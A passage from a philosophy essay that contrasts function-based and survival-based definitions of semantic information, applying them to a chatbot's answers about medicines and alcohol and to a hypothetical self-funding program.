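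### A function without a stake in survival

Function-based and survival-based definitions of meaning can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a language model's words refer to anything. Kolchinsky and Wolpert published their survival-based definition in 2018, before modern chatbots, so applying it to a chatbot extends their theory to a case they did not discuss.

Suppose people ask a chatbot which medicines are safe to take with alcohol, and half of those medicines are safe. For each medicine, the chatbot has an internal state that matches the truth 90% of the time and determines its answer. The state therefore carries 0.53 bits of Shannon information about whether the medicine is safe. If training preserved this state because it led to true answers, then on a function-based theory the state means either that the medicine is safe or that it isn't, and the state is false in the other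 10% of cases.

To apply the survival definition, we scramble the correlation between the state and the medicines, so that the answers are right only half the time. The users get worse advice, and some may come to harm, but the model stays on the company's servers, which still have power. If viability is the model's chance of still existing an hour later, scrambling doesn't change it, so the amount of semantic information is zero.

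The two definitions disagree because training resembles natural selection in only one respect. Training, including training on human feedback, preserves patterns of connections that produce good answers, as natural selection preserves genes that help organisms reproduce. But what the finished model says does not keep it in existence, because the company maintains it. Coelho Mollo and Millière obscure this difference in their blog post when they require that the information "helped the system's persistence and/or reproduction". On Shea's theory, which Williams applies to language models, learning from feedback can provide functions even if it does not help the system survive.

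A researcher could make the definitions agree more often by choosing a different measure of viability, such as how long the chatbot stays in service over a year. A company might withdraw a chatbot whose answers were no better than guesses, so the 0.53 bits would help to keep it in service. But by this measure, anything that keeps customers is valuable. If customers preferred to hear that their medicines were safe, accurate information could shorten the chatbot's time in service and so have a negative value. Under a function-based theory, the accurate answers would still be correct if training had rewarded truth.

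The definitions can also disagree the other way round. Suppose a program pays for its own server by answering questions, and stops running for good when its money runs out. If its connections came about by chance, like Swampman's brain, its states would at first have no functions, because no training or selection had shaped them. But scrambling its information would soon make it run out of money, so on the survival definition that information would be meaningful from the start.
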